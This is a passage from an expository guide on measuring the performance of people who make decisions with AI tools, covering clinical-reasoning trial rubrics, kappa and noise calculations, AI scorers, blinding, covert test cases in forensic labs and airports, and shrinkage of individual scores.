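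For each case, the physician named three possible diagnoses and listed the findings for and against each. The physician then chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. The rubric has 19 points:

- one for each plausible diagnosis (3);
- up to two for the supporting findings and two for the opposing findings of each diagnosis (12);
- two for the best final diagnosis, or one for a plausible or insufficiently specific one (2);
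- up to two for the next steps (2).

Physicians still earned points for sound reasoning about a wrong diagnosis. They could get most of the marks for findings while pursuing the wrong disease, and naming the right one was worth only about a tenth of the total. This scoring suits a study of reasoning, but it would be a poor way to decide who is safe to practise.

Three physicians with experience assessing clinical reasoning first scored 65 pilot cases from 13 people outside the trial, and the team revised the rubric where the physicians disagreed. Two of the physicians then scored each trial case without knowing which group it came from. When their totals differed by more than 10%, they met and tried to agree. Their weighted kappa was 0.66, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

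The physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −4 to 8), which is less than half a point on a 19-point scale. The researchers also gave the cases to GPT-4 alone three times, using a prompt they had refined, and mixed its answers with the physicians' for scoring. Its median was 92%, an estimated 16 percentage points above the physicians without it, though the interval ran from 2 to 30.

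The trial is too small to prove that physicians can't make use of a language model, though many readers took it as proof. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the interval is consistent with a modest benefit, and that the usual explanations for the result, such as poor prompting or doctors dismissing suggestions that contradicted their first impression, remain untested.

### What later trials changed

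Newer models have replaced that version of GPT-4, and the later trials mostly found that assistance helps. The management trial randomised 92 physicians over five cases. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reused Goh's cases and rubric with a customised GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on the differences. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* covers 58 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a course on using such models.

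| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Management trial | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion first | 75% | 85% | 87–90% |
| Everett and colleagues, AI's opinion second | 75% | 82% | 87–90% |
| Pakistan trial, diagnosis | 42.6% | 71.4% | 11.5 points above the assisted group |

The first row reports medians and the others report averages. Everett and colleagues give slightly different figures for the AI alone in different places. The assisted physicians did not score above the AI alone in any trial, although the gap in the management trial was negligible.

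The Pakistani result is the most striking, but it is easy to misread. Both groups took the course, so the trial measures the effect of access to the model, not of the training. The unaided group also started far below Goh's physicians, which left more room to gain. In Everett's trial, the 75% comes from the first answers of the physicians who got the AI's opinion second, so for them the comparison is before-and-after, and they also had a second look at the case. The AI's second opinion wasn't independent either. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the physician's own diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first.

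Advice can also lower scores when it contains errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in which 44 physicians could consult AI recommendations on six cases. For half of the physicians, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the others. If the errors did not lower scores on the three cases with sound advice, the loss on the other three was about twice the overall difference of 11.6 points.

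In the simulated consultations, Cusacovich and colleagues found that doctors included the correct diagnosis among their top three 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's maker, and the unaided doctors could not look anything up, whereas those in Goh's study could.

The percentages in different rows of the table don't measure the same thing. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that studies in this field tend to use their own rubrics. Scores of 36% for managing patients and 74% for diagnosing them therefore don't show which is harder. Another review, *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), suggests that scoring may partly explain why AI assistance helped in the management trial but made little difference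 in Goh's.

The management trial did not deduct points for wrong statements, so a physician could gain points by adding more suggestions, up to a maximum for each question. Longer answers scored higher, and adjusting for length reduced the benefit of assistance from 6.5 points to 3.7. The researchers rated harm separately and found little difference between the groups, with severe harm in 7.7% of assisted answers and 7.5% of the others.

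Scores also depend on how points are added up. Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, scored AI models on 615 business-school questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 earned 88.4% when each criterion counted separately, but it met every criterion on only 49.6% of the questions. Partial credit is reasonable for an essay, but when an approver must check a command's target, its permissions and the backup, completing two of the three checks may be no better than completing none.

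### Bringing scorers to a common standard

Scorers also make judgments, so they differ for the same reasons as operators. For example, one scorer might mark an answer "partially correct" and another might mark it "correct". More precise criteria only partly reduce this disagreement. Example answers help more, particularly ones near the border between two scores. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* (2026) describes a set of three medical summaries that experts had already scored. The researchers chose them to show every score on the rubric and gave them to AI scorers as a guide. Human scorers can use such a set in the same way.

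Before real scoring starts, the scorers mark a batch of answers separately, then compare results and discuss any differences. Often the rubric needs rewriting. They repeat this with new answers until agreement stops improving, as Goh's team did with its pilot cases. Once real scoring starts, two people should mark each answer, or at least a random sample. Slipping in a few answers they marked weeks earlier will show whether they have become stricter or more lenient.

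In their 2025 preprint, *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett and colleagues reconciled any two scores that differed by more than two points. Scorers used their expert opinion to judge the correctness of everything except the final diagnosis. Even so, the unaided physicians averaged 75%, close to the 74% in Goh's trial with different scorers, which is mildly reassuring about the rubric. The intraclass correlation between scorers, which compares the variation between answers with the variation between scorers, was 0.91. Such figures should be calculated from the scores people gave before discussing them, because reconciling scores makes them agree.

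### Cohen's kappa by hand

Two scorers who mark at random will agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how far they do better than that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two scorers mark 100 answers as acceptable or unacceptable. Both accept 45 and both reject 40. The first scorer alone accepts 5 more, and the second alone accepts another 10. They agree on 85, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first scorer accepts 50% overall and the second 55%. By chance they would both accept 0.50 × 0.55 = 0.275 of the answers and both reject 0.50 × 0.45 = 0.225, which makes chance agreement 0.50. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.70.

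Now suppose that nearly all the answers are good. Both scorers accept 89, both reject 1, and each rejects 5 that the other accepts. They agree on 90 answers, more than before. But each accepts 94%, so chance agreement is 0.94² + 0.06² = 0.887, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.887) / (1 − 0.887), or about 0.11. The low kappa is justified, because each scorer rejected six answers and only one of those was the same.

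Kappa also changes with the mix of answers, even when the scorers stay the same. If two scorers each make mistakes on 5% of answers, independently of each other, they agree on 90.5% of answers whatever the mix. Their kappa is 0.81 if half of the answers are truly unacceptable, but 0.40 if only 4% are. So a kappa from an enriched set can't be compared with one from routine work, and a report should also give the raw counts.

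For scores on a scale, weighted kappa counts a three-point disagreement as worse than a one-point disagreement. Agreement can be poor on some cases even when the overall kappa is high. In the management trial, the pooled kappa was 0.80, but kappa for individual cases ranged from 0.58 to 0.90.

### AI systems as scorers

Double scoring by experts is slow and expensive, so organisations will want to use AI for it. *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (Globerson, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) compared AI and human scorers of teamwork at Google. People aged 18 to 25 chatted with AI teammates to complete a task, and two education experts rated how they handled conflict and managed the project. Even after several rounds of calibration, the experts' kappa with each other was only 0.45 to 0.64. The AI scorer agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

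Matching experts is a low bar when they agree only moderately with each other. Globerson and colleagues also fitted the AI's final scores to human ratings, although they tested each conversation with a model fitted without that conversation's rating. An organisation with its own rubric would need its own human ratings to do the same.

The same researchers tried an AI scorer on a creative task completed by 280 school students. They used 100 submissions to improve the rubric and the AI's instructions, then tested the scorer on the other 180. The AI's agreement with the experts on single items, each scored from 0 to 2, had a kappa of 0.66. The correlation between their total scores was 0.88, partly because errors on single items cancel out in the total. But a correlation ignores constant differences, so an AI that gave every student three points too few could still have a correlation of 1, and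 many of those students might fail a fixed pass mark.

To check their AI scorer, Patel and colleagues had three trained annotators write their own rubrics for a subset of questions and grade the answers before seeing any automated rubric or score, so the AI's judgment could not influence theirs. Others could use the same method.

An AI scorer may also favour answers that resemble its own. This would matter more for operators who work with AI tools than for school students, because an operator who accepts the tool's advice often hands in something close to the tool's wording. If the scorer is the same model as the tool or a related one, it may give such answers extra marks for their phrasing. It may also share the tool's mistakes, and could then mark down an operator who correctly rejects wrong advice and give more marks to one who accepts it. High overall agreement with human scorers would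 not rule this out, since wrong-advice cases may be a small share of the total.

An organisation can test whether an AI scorer favours AI-assisted answers by having human scorers, who don't know which answers involved AI, mark a sample that the AI also marks. If the AI scores unaided answers one point higher than the humans do and assisted answers eight points higher, the estimated bias is seven points. Using a scorer from a different developer may reduce this bias, though models trained on similar text can make similar mistakes. In cases where the operator was given wrong advice, it is safer to have the AI scorer check only whether the operator's decision matches a reference answer that people set without seeing any AI output.

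## Blinding operators, reviewers and scorers

Goh's scorers did not know which physicians had used GPT-4, and Cusacovich's reference diagnoses came from physicians who had not seen the assistant's output. Both teams used blinding, which means withholding information that could sway someone's judgment. Readers learn little from the word "blinded" unless they are also told who did not know what. An organisation can blind four different people, and each case guards against a different error.

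| Person | Does not know | Error this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | That the case is a test | Taking more care than on an ordinary day |
| Second reviewer | What the first person decided | Agreeing with a mistake because a colleague has already made it |
| Reference panel | What the tool advised | Building the tool's errors into the reference answers |
| Scorer | Who decided, and whether with AI | Marking the person's reputation, or marking for or against AI |

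Blinding one group doesn't make up for failing to blind another. Even if a hospital's radiologists can't tell which scans are tests, their scores will be misleading if the panel that set the correct answers had seen the software's marks. The software's advice can also reach the panel indirectly, for example through the original report if the radiologist who wrote it was using the software.

### Covert test cases

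*Solving Daubert's Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing*, a law review article, describes a study of how much better clinical laboratories perform when they know they are being tested. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention compared declared tests with tests disguised as ordinary work using false paperwork. Most laboratories had perfect scores on the declared tests, and the same laboratories scored at least 27 percentage points lower on the disguised ones. For the declared tests, the laboratories had picked their most experienced staff, repeated the analysis or sent the sample to another laboratory. A radiologist who takes a test alone can't do most of that, so the gap between her declared and disguised scores is probably smaller, though she can still spend more time on each image.

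The Houston Forensic Science Center (2015), which analyses evidence mainly for the city's police, announced that analysts in three of its nine disciplines no longer knew whether a case was real or a test. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the tests are made. A quality division, separate from the laboratory sections, makes up a case with a fictitious suspect, a genuine police case number and the name of an officer who has agreed to its use. For a drink-driving case, the staff buy blood with a known alcohol concentration. For a burglary, a volunteer handles a tool, and the volunteer's fingerprints go into the local database under a false name. The package then goes through the police property room like any other. The target number of test cases is 5% of each section's monthly cases.

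By the end of 2018, analysts had completed 901 of these cases. They knew about 40 of them, which were second checks, and recognised 51 of the other 861, or about 6%. The rate was 3% in toxicology and 11% among drug samples. The clues included submission forms with handwriting too neat for a police officer, and a crowbar with fingerprints that, according to one examiner, didn't match how people hold one.

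Analysts completed all 901 cases satisfactorily. When *n* tests produce no errors, the true error rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, so the toxicology section's 381 error-free results put its error rate below roughly 0.8%. The evidence about any single analyst is weaker. Eight toxicologists shared the first 317 cases, about 40 each, so an individual's error rate could still be as high as 7%.

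The scoring also partly explains the perfect record. A fingerprint case counts as satisfactory even when no print develops, as long as the analyst used the right technique. *Blind testing in firearms* covers 51 mock cases up to June 2021, also with no unsatisfactory results. But examiners answered "inconclusive" in 40.3% of the comparisons that had a definite correct answer.

An organisation can learn more from a declared test with difficult cases than from a blind test with easy ones. *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence* (Scurich and Albright, 2026) examines a commercial test from 2023 in which examiners compared four bullets with those from a known gun. None of the four came from that gun. One was from an obviously different type of weapon, and 19% of the answers on the other three were false matches.

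Houston spent about $30,000 on supplies in 2018, nearly all of it on blood tubes, compared with about $28,000 on the commercial tests it also bought. Labour costs more. Hundl and colleagues estimate that a programme needs at least two full-time people.

Airports can run covert tests far more easily with Threat Image Projection, software that inserts fictional threats into baggage X-rays. Once an airport has the software and a library of images, each further test takes only the seconds a screener needs to read the software's message and look at the bag again. Suppose the software inserts one threat in every 100 bags and a screener checks 500 bags a shift. She will see 400 fictional threats in 80 shifts, whereas a Houston toxicologist took almost three years to complete 40 tests. If she detects 80% of the threats, 400 tests are enough to measure that rate with a standard error of 2 percentage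 points.

The airport's test is narrower, though, because a projected knife shows only whether the screener reads the image correctly, not what happens when a colleague opens the bag. Houston's mock cases go through the whole process. In one, a supervisor and an analyst both missed a ticked box for fingerprint work, and the laboratory added a third check. On another occasion, a refrigerator holding 529 blood samples failed for nearly four hours. Because sixteen were mock samples with known alcohol levels, managers could test whether the warmth had altered them, and found that it had not.

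Planting test proposals among those of an AI agent also takes little effort, because a computer can produce them, but an approver can inspect a proposal more closely than a screener can inspect a picture. If a planted request names a folder that doesn't exist, only careful approvers will look for it and discover the test. The organisers therefore need to create a convincing fake folder.

### Consent, trust and disruption

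Some scholars expected analysts to see covert testing as underhand. The usual response is to tell staff in advance that they will receive disguised tests, without saying which cases they are. A US federal committee on forensic standards recommends this, and Houston did it. The warning makes the tests less realistic, because people who know that any case might be a test may work more carefully on all of them. Employers would probably welcome the extra care, but the scores then reflect work done under that warning and may not hold if the programme stops.

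Trust in blind testing depends on how mistakes are handled. Houston's managers promised to treat errors found in blind tests like any other quality problem. The laboratory's director also offered analysts a $10 coffee card for spotting a test, and they owed him a dollar for a false claim. *Solving Daubert's Dilemma* reports negligible resistance, but it draws mainly on interviews with managers, and no analyst had yet failed a test, which makes acceptance easier to keep. An organisation that expects failures should decide beforehand who will see an individual's results and whether those results can affect pay or employment.

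The most practical objection to mock cases is disruption. Each one takes time from a real case, and false records can contaminate real systems. The county sheriff lets Houston's laboratory place five false identities at a time in the fingerprint database and removes them afterwards, but the laboratory has not obtained a similar arrangement for the national DNA database. A fictitious claimant could delay a real one in a welfare office, and a fictitious patient could take up a clinic appointment in a hospital. Someone outside the team has to know about every planted case and stop its consequences in time. Houston tells the officer whose name it uses in a mock case, so that a phone call from an analyst doesn't expose the test.

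One reason to accept the difficulties of blind testing is that open tests can't detect people who do the work properly only when they know they are being tested. Annie Dookhan, a chemist at the Massachusetts state drug laboratory, issued reports on evidence she had never tested, and the scandal ended with the dismissal of charges in 36,000 drug cases.

### What a second reader sees

Checking operators' real work removes the need for planted cases. Such checks are especially important in lung screening, because nobody looks again at a scan reported as clear until the next round two years later. In NELSON, a large European screening trial, half of the cancers that surfaced between rounds had been visible on the previous scan, but radiologists had overlooked or misjudged them.

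HLH, the lung screening company, tracks high referral rates separately and uses double reading to look for misses. According to Babar and colleagues, it draws a random 5% of reports coded green, meaning the radiologist found nothing needing action. It balances the sample by site and by radiologist and distributes the scans at random among its other radiologists. The second reader sees the images, the original report and the green code, then grades the report as satisfactory, satisfactory with learning points, or unsatisfactory. Cases given either of the two lower grades go to a panel of radiologists with at least four years' experience of lung screening. The panel members don't see the second reader's opinion or, at first, each other's. They then agree on a grade, and HLH tells the original radiologist and, if the patient needs attention, the screening site.

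Only the panel is blinded in what Babar and colleagues call "blinded double reading". The second reader knows the first reader's answer before looking at the images. The panel receives only cases that she has faulted, so it can overturn her criticism but can never find a nodule she overlooked. Its members can also infer that a colleague has criticised any case they receive. The blinding in HLH's protocol therefore protects radiologists from unfair criticism much better than it protects patients from a miss by both readers.

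The risk is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Scurich and Albright argue that a second examiner who knows the first conclusion tends to reinforce errors. They want forensic laboratories to abandon the practice, but they say the effectiveness of blind checking still needs research. In Houston's routine firearms work, the second examiner can read the first one's notes. Managers hid the notes in 40 cases, and the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight, all of which they settled by discussion. Houston has no matching figure for cases with visible notes, so we don't know how many of those eight disagreements would have disappeared if the second examiner had seen the notes.

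Blinding cannot correct a shared misunderstanding either. In 2024, three examiners at Rhode Island's crime laboratory declared an impossible match between items from two different types of firearm. Scurich and Albright attribute the error to a poor understanding of basic gun features.

Anchoring in HLH's system would make the results look better than they are. Suppose 2% of green reports contain a serious miss. Second readers who find 70% of these misses on their own would fault 1.4% of reports. If seeing the original report reduced the share they find to 40%, they would fault only 0.8%, and the radiologists would appear more accurate. In the Yorkshire trial from which HLH took its 5% sample, reviewers finally judged 1% of negative scans unsatisfactory. That rate could be low because the first readers were careful, because the second readers deferred to them, or both.

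Hiding the report would not be enough, because every scan in the sample is green and the second readers know it. HLH would also have to mix in scans on which the first reader had found something. HLH describes the present design as primarily educational, and the second reader has good reason to see the report, because she has to grade it and she learns from her colleagues' wording and thresholds. But she could read it after recording her own findings from the images.

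HLH also has enough scans to measure the effect. It could randomly assign second readers to see the report either first or only after committing to their own judgment. At the rates assumed above, it would need about 4,700 scans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The company reports more than 40,000 scans a month. If three-quarters are green, the 5% sample supplies 1,500 a month, and the experiment would take a little over six months.

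### Staged unblinding

In staged unblinding, a reviewer or scorer commits to a judgment before seeing each new piece of information. Patel and colleagues used it in 2026 to check their automated scoring of AI answers to business-school questions. The annotators, all trained in grading such cases, worked through seven steps:

1. Judge whether the question and the instructor's solution are usable.
2. Write a rubric of their own.
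3. See the AI's answer for the first time and mark it with that rubric.
4. See the automated rubric and rate it.
5. See the automated score, with its reasoning, and rate it.
6. Compare the two rubrics.
7. Compare the two scores.

All three annotators completed the same ten assignments. The scores they gave in step 3 had a correlation of 0.54 with the automated ones. Human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other 40% of the time, compared with 47% for pairs of humans. After the reveal, the annotators rated every automated rubric and 96% of the automated scores at least mainly acceptable. Agreement and acceptability are different measures, so the gap between them doesn't measure anchoring. But if the annotators had seen the automated scores from the start, the study would have produced only the more flattering acceptability ratings.

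The method removes only the influences it delays. The annotators had the instructor's solution from the beginning, and the automated rubric came from the same solution, so part of the agreement comes from this shared source.

The same approach could be used for decisions made with a tool. A scorer looks at a mammogram and records her own answer, then sees the radiologist's decision and scores it. Next she sees the software's marks on the image, and finally the biopsy result. She may change her score at each stage, but the system keeps the earlier one. If scorers often lower a score once they learn that the woman had cancer, the organisation has a direct measure of outcome bias. The extra stages take time, so it makes sense to use them on a sample.

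### Where blinding breaks down

Scorers can still recognise AI-assisted answers without names, because these answers may be longer and more evenly organised, or contain phrases that the scorers know from using the same tool. To reduce these clues, operators can answer in a fixed form, with a diagnosis, a next step and a probability. An editor can also rewrite all the answers to a common length and style, but a second person then has to check that the content hasn't changed. A bare decision such as "recall" or "clear" leaves hardly any trace of the tool, which is one advantage of scoring decisions over essays.

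In small groups, people recognise each other's work. In a clinic with four radiologists, each will know the others' favourite phrases. Two Houston drug analysts who worked near each other compared results, saw that their samples were almost identical and realised both were tests. Exchanging cases with another organisation helps, but outsiders don't know local habits. The Dutch national police hid 21 tests among 779 real firearms cases, and examiners spotted three because each contained cartridge cases from more than one gun of the same calibre, which they rarely saw in practice.

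Anonymous comparison also hides facts that can explain a bad score. An operator may have scored badly because she was in her tenth hour of work or because her manager discouraged overrides, and retraining her would fix neither problem. The scorer should not have this information, but whoever decides how to respond to the score should. Operators need whatever information a competent person would use on the case. In Houston, for example, DNA analysts may need to use the full case report to decide which part of a shirt to test, while toxicologists need little more than the type of offence.

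### Checking whether it held

After marking each answer, scorers can guess whether the operator had AI assistance. Bang's blinding index is the number of right guesses minus the number of wrong ones, divided by the number of answers. It is 0 for guessing at random and 1 for complete recognition. Suppose scorers mark 50 assisted and 50 unaided answers. On the assisted ones they guess right 30 times, guess wrong 10 times and say "can't tell" 10 times, so the index is 0.4, which means they recognised some of the assisted answers. On the unaided ones they are right 20 times and wrong 20 times, so it is 0. The index must be calculated separately for each group, because a scorer who always guessed "assisted" would be right half the time overall, the same as guessing at random.

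Scorers may guess correctly which answers were AI-assisted even when the wording doesn't reveal it. If AI improves the answers and scorers assume that good ones are assisted, they will often be right. To test whether believing an answer was assisted affects its mark, the organisers can give two groups of scorers the same answers, labelled "with AI" for one group and "without AI" for the other. Any difference in marks beyond chance then comes from the label.

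Organisations can check whether operators notice covert tests by counting how many they report. Houston rewards analysts for reporting them, and the reasons analysts give help the quality division make better fakes, although Hundl and colleagues say the reward also made analysts hyperaware of the programme. Some operators may notice a test and say nothing, so it also helps to compare how long they spend on planted and real cases of similar difficulty. An approver who takes 15 seconds over most requests and 50 over the planted ones has probably noticed something. The organisation should then report the score with and without the cases that operators recognised, which Houston does not do in its tally of satisfactory results.

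Second readers need their own test. HLH could put old scans with a confirmed miss back into the double-reading queue, each with its original, mistaken green report attached. The share of these reports that second readers mark as wrong would show how often the current protocol catches such misses.

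## How operators differ, and how much of it is chance

When two radiologists judge the same cases under the same rules, one usually scores higher. Part of the gap comes from a lasting difference between them, and part comes from chance and might vanish or reverse if they took the test again. A manager who can't separate the two will retrain people who were unlucky.

### Bias and noise

Bias is the average error in a set of judgments, and noise is unwanted variation between judgments of the same case. Suppose four radiologists measure an 8 mm wide lung nodule at 9, 11, 7 and 9 mm. Their errors are 1, 3, −1 and 1 mm, so the bias is 1 mm. The measurements deviate from their own average of 9 mm by 0, 2, −2 and 0 mm. The average of the squared deviations, called the variance, is 2 mm², and the noise is its square root, about 1.4 mm.

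Bias and noise combine into the total error in a fixed way:

mean squared error = bias² + variance = bias² + noise²

For the nodule, the mean squared error is (1 + 9 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 3, and the squared bias plus the squared noise is 1 + 2 = 3. The two are always equal because each error is the bias plus a deviation from the average, and the deviations add up to zero. Slides from the National Academies compare a set of estimates that has a bias of 3.16 and no noise with one that has a noise of 3.16 and no bias. Both have a mean squared error of about 10.

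An organisation can measure noise without knowing the right answer, but it needs a reference answer to measure bias. If the nodule turned out to be 10 mm wide, all four errors would change by the same amount, so their spread would stay the same.

### Level, pattern and occasion noise

In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein divide system noise, the total variation between interchangeable professionals, into parts. Level noise is the difference between operators' average judgments, as when one judge gives longer sentences on average than another. Pattern noise is an operator's own reaction to particular cases, as when a strict judge is lenient with white-collar criminals. Occasion noise is variation in one person's judgments of the same case at different times. *Precision in the Face of Noise*, an article for radiation oncologists, counts occasion noise as part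 of pattern noise.

Suppose three claims adjusters each estimate the cost of repairing four damaged cars, then do it again a month later without recognising the cars. Each cell shows both estimates, in hundreds of pounds.

| | Car 1 | Car 2 | Car 3 | Car 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjuster A | 18, 26 | 26, 26 | 48, 40 | 64, 64 | 39 |
| Adjuster B | 12, 12 | 44, 36 | 58, 58 | 66, 74 | 45 |
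| Adjuster C | 26, 26 | 50, 58 | 48, 48 | 80, 72 | 51 |
| Average | 20 | 40 | 50 | 70 | 45 |
| Final repair bill | 14 | 34 | 44 | 64 | 39 |

- **Level:** The adjusters' averages are 6 below, equal to and 6 above the overall average of 45. The mean of the squares is (36 + 0 + 36) / 3 = 24.
- **Stable pattern:** Car 1 averages 20 and Adjuster A runs 6 low, so one would expect 14 from her. Her two estimates average 22, which is 8 too high. Of the twelve pairs of adjuster and car, six are off by 8 in this way and six by nothing, so the mean square is 6 × 64 / 12 = 32.
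- **Occasion:** Twelve of the 24 estimates lie 4 away from the average of their own pair, and the other twelve match it. The mean square is 12 × 16 / 24 = 8.

The total is 64, so system noise is 8, or £800. The adjusters' average is also £600 above the bill for every car, which adds a squared bias of 36. The mean squared error is therefore 100, or a typical error of £1,000.

Averages can mislead. Adjuster A's average of 39 matches the bills exactly, but she overestimates Car 1 by £800 and underestimates Car 2 by £800. Telling each adjuster how far her average is above or below the group's would remove only 24 of the 100 points of squared error, even if everyone corrected for it perfectly. According to the National Academies slides, which use criminal sentencing as their example, pattern noise is the largest of the three kinds of noise.

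Separating stable pattern noise from occasion noise requires operators to judge the same case more than once, as the adjusters did. A shared case set should therefore contain some repeats, spaced far enough apart that operators don't recognise them. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making* (Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey in which surgeons gave opinions on the same 19 cases at different times. In 12 of the cases, at least a fifth of the answers reversed.

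Tools can have occasion noise too. Many systems built on language models give varying answers. Sibony told McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise* that a machine will give the same judgments as long as its algorithm doesn't change, which is true of a fixed formula but not of these systems. In *Better Deck or Different Judge?* (2026), an AI model graded identical slide decks twice. The intraclass correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.77 in one round and 0.78 in another, and decks graded in the same session seemed to shift together. An unchanged deck's score could move by about 8 points. Two operators who consult such a tool about the same case may therefore get different advice. Showing everyone the same saved advice keeps this noise out of a test, but the test then understates how much decisions vary in routine work.

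### Noise audits

In a noise audit, an organisation gives many people the same cases and measures how far their answers differ. According to Insurance Thought Leadership, Kahneman ran one in 2015 with 48 underwriters, the people who set premiums, at a large insurance company. Its executives expected the underwriters' prices for the same case to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%. With a difference that large, one underwriter might ask for $9,500 and another for $16,700.

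The percentage for two randomly chosen people is the difference between their prices divided by the average of the two. Here the difference is $7,200 and the average is $13,100, which gives 55%. Commoncog's *How To Reduce Decision Noise* repeats this for every pair of people, then averages over the pairs and the cases. It reports results of 48% and 60% from two financial firms whose executives had expected 5 to 10%. Conversable Economist's *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (2019) quotes Kahneman giving the figure as 50%. The numbers vary between accounts, but all are several times what executives guessed.

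strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021) gives 55% as the median for the underwriters and 43% as the median for claims adjusters at the same company. The book's authors also asked 828 executives in various industries how much variation they would expect, and the median answer was again 10%. Because noise enters the total error as a square, differences five and a half times as large as expected mean about thirty times as much squared error from noise.

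These errors don't cancel out. The $16,700 quote may lose a good customer to a competitor, and the $9,500 quote may win a customer who costs more than she pays. One senior executive put the yearly cost of underwriting noise in the hundreds of millions of dollars, but that was a single person's estimate.

The 55% figure does not show which underwriters were right. It also doesn't separate level noise from pattern noise, so it gives the insurer little idea of what to do. If most of the noise were level noise, telling each underwriter how her prices compare with the average might remove much of it. To address pattern noise, the insurer would need to look more closely at the kinds of cases on which underwriters disagree.

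People must judge the cases independently, or the audit will underestimate the noise. Kahneman told McKinsey Quarterly that case conferences would be ideal for an audit if everyone judged the material before the meeting. Usually one person presents the case and the others move towards that person's view.

For yes-or-no decisions, an auditor can use the share of operator pairs who disagree, since a percentage difference between two such answers is meaningless. If 30% of radiologists would recall a particular woman for more tests, two radiologists chosen at random will disagree about her 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42% of the time.

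Audits in other fields may define the components differently. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) found that noise in the labels people give to questions used to test AI systems could shift estimates of human performance by almost 10% and estimates of ChatGPT's by more than 4%. Their first formula for pattern noise measures how much the questions' average labels differ. They show that it gives 0.49 even when everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not. Their replacement takes the standard deviation of the labels on each question, then the standard deviation of those figures. It would give zero if the annotators split evenly on every question, which is the greatest disagreement possible. Neither formula's result is comparable with the pattern noise in the adjusters' table.

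### How much chance alone produces

The strategy+business article also says that radiologists' miss rates in breast screening range from zero to more than 50%. This range means little without the number of cancers each radiologist saw. Suppose 100 equally skilled radiologists each miss 20% of cancers in the long run, and each sees ten. By chance alone, about eleven will miss none and about three will miss at least half.

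Equally good operators will get different test scores by chance. An operator whose true accuracy is 85% will average 51 correct out of 60 cases, but her score will vary from test to test with a standard error of √(0.85 × 0.15 / 60), or about 4.6 percentage points. Among forty such operators, the best and worst scores will typically lie a little over four standard errors apart, which is about 20 points. The top scorer would get around 95% and the bottom scorer around 75%, and a manager could reasonably conclude that one was excellent and the other needed help. Using four times as many cases would halve the gap.

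Those figures apply when each operator gets her own random draw of cases. Some of the 4.6 points come from the luck of drawing easy or hard cases, which a shared set removes. Suppose operators get each of 45 cases right 95% of the time and each of the other 15 right 55% of the time. Average accuracy is still 85%, but the standard error falls to 4.0 points and the typical gap among forty operators to about 17. If everyone always got 48 cases right and had a 25% chance on each of the other 12, the standard error would be only 2.5 points and the gap about 11. A shared set therefore helps more when cases vary widely in difficulty, but it doesn't remove the chance in each person's own answers.

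### Shrinkage and control limits

Shrinkage means moving each operator's score towards the group average, by an amount that depends on how much of the spread is probably chance. Suppose forty operators average 85% on 60 cases, and the standard deviation of their scores is 5.5 points. Taking the cases as equally hard, the calculation is as follows:

1. The variance of the scores is 5.5², or about 30.
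2. Chance accounts for 4.6², or about 21.
3. The remaining 9 is the variance in true accuracy, so true accuracy has a standard deviation of about 3 points.
4. The share of the observed variance that reflects real differences is 9/30, or 0.3.
5. Each operator keeps 0.3 of her distance from the average. A score of 95% becomes 88%, and a score of 75% becomes 82%.

Shrinkage keeps the operators in the same order but reduces the gap between first and last from 20 points to 6. The estimates still have a standard error of about 2.5 points, so the order of people in the middle is close to meaningless. Shrinkage can be unfair to someone who is exceptional, because it treats part of her result as luck until she has judged more cases. If the group mixes trainees with consultants, it's better to shrink each person's estimate towards the average of her own group.

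Control limits mark the range within which an operator's score could easily fall by chance, and the organisation investigates only scores outside it. With limits two standard errors either side of 85%, scores from about 76% to 94% pass, and around two of forty equally good operators will fall outside the limits on each test. Limits of three standard errors run from about 71% to 99% and produce a false alarm about once in ten tests of the whole group. But an operator whose true accuracy is 75% would score below the wider limits in fewer than one test in four, and below the narrower limits in a little over half. An organisation can use the narrow limits to decide whom to test again, and require a score outside the wide limits before doing anything that affects someone's job.

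### Treating operators and cases as samples

Chance also affects studies of whether a tool helps a group of operators. Petrick, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* that the US Food and Drug Administration generally requires a reader study when a clinician has to interpret a device's output. The usual design is a multi-reader multi-case study, in which several readers judge the same cases with and without the device.

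A hospital that reads such a study wants to know what will happen with its own radiologists and its own patients. The readers and cases in the study are samples of those larger groups, and a different sample of either might have given a different result. A simplified formula for the uncertainty has three parts:

variance of the measured gain = V(operators) / number of operators + V(cases) / number of cases + V(rest) / (operators × cases)

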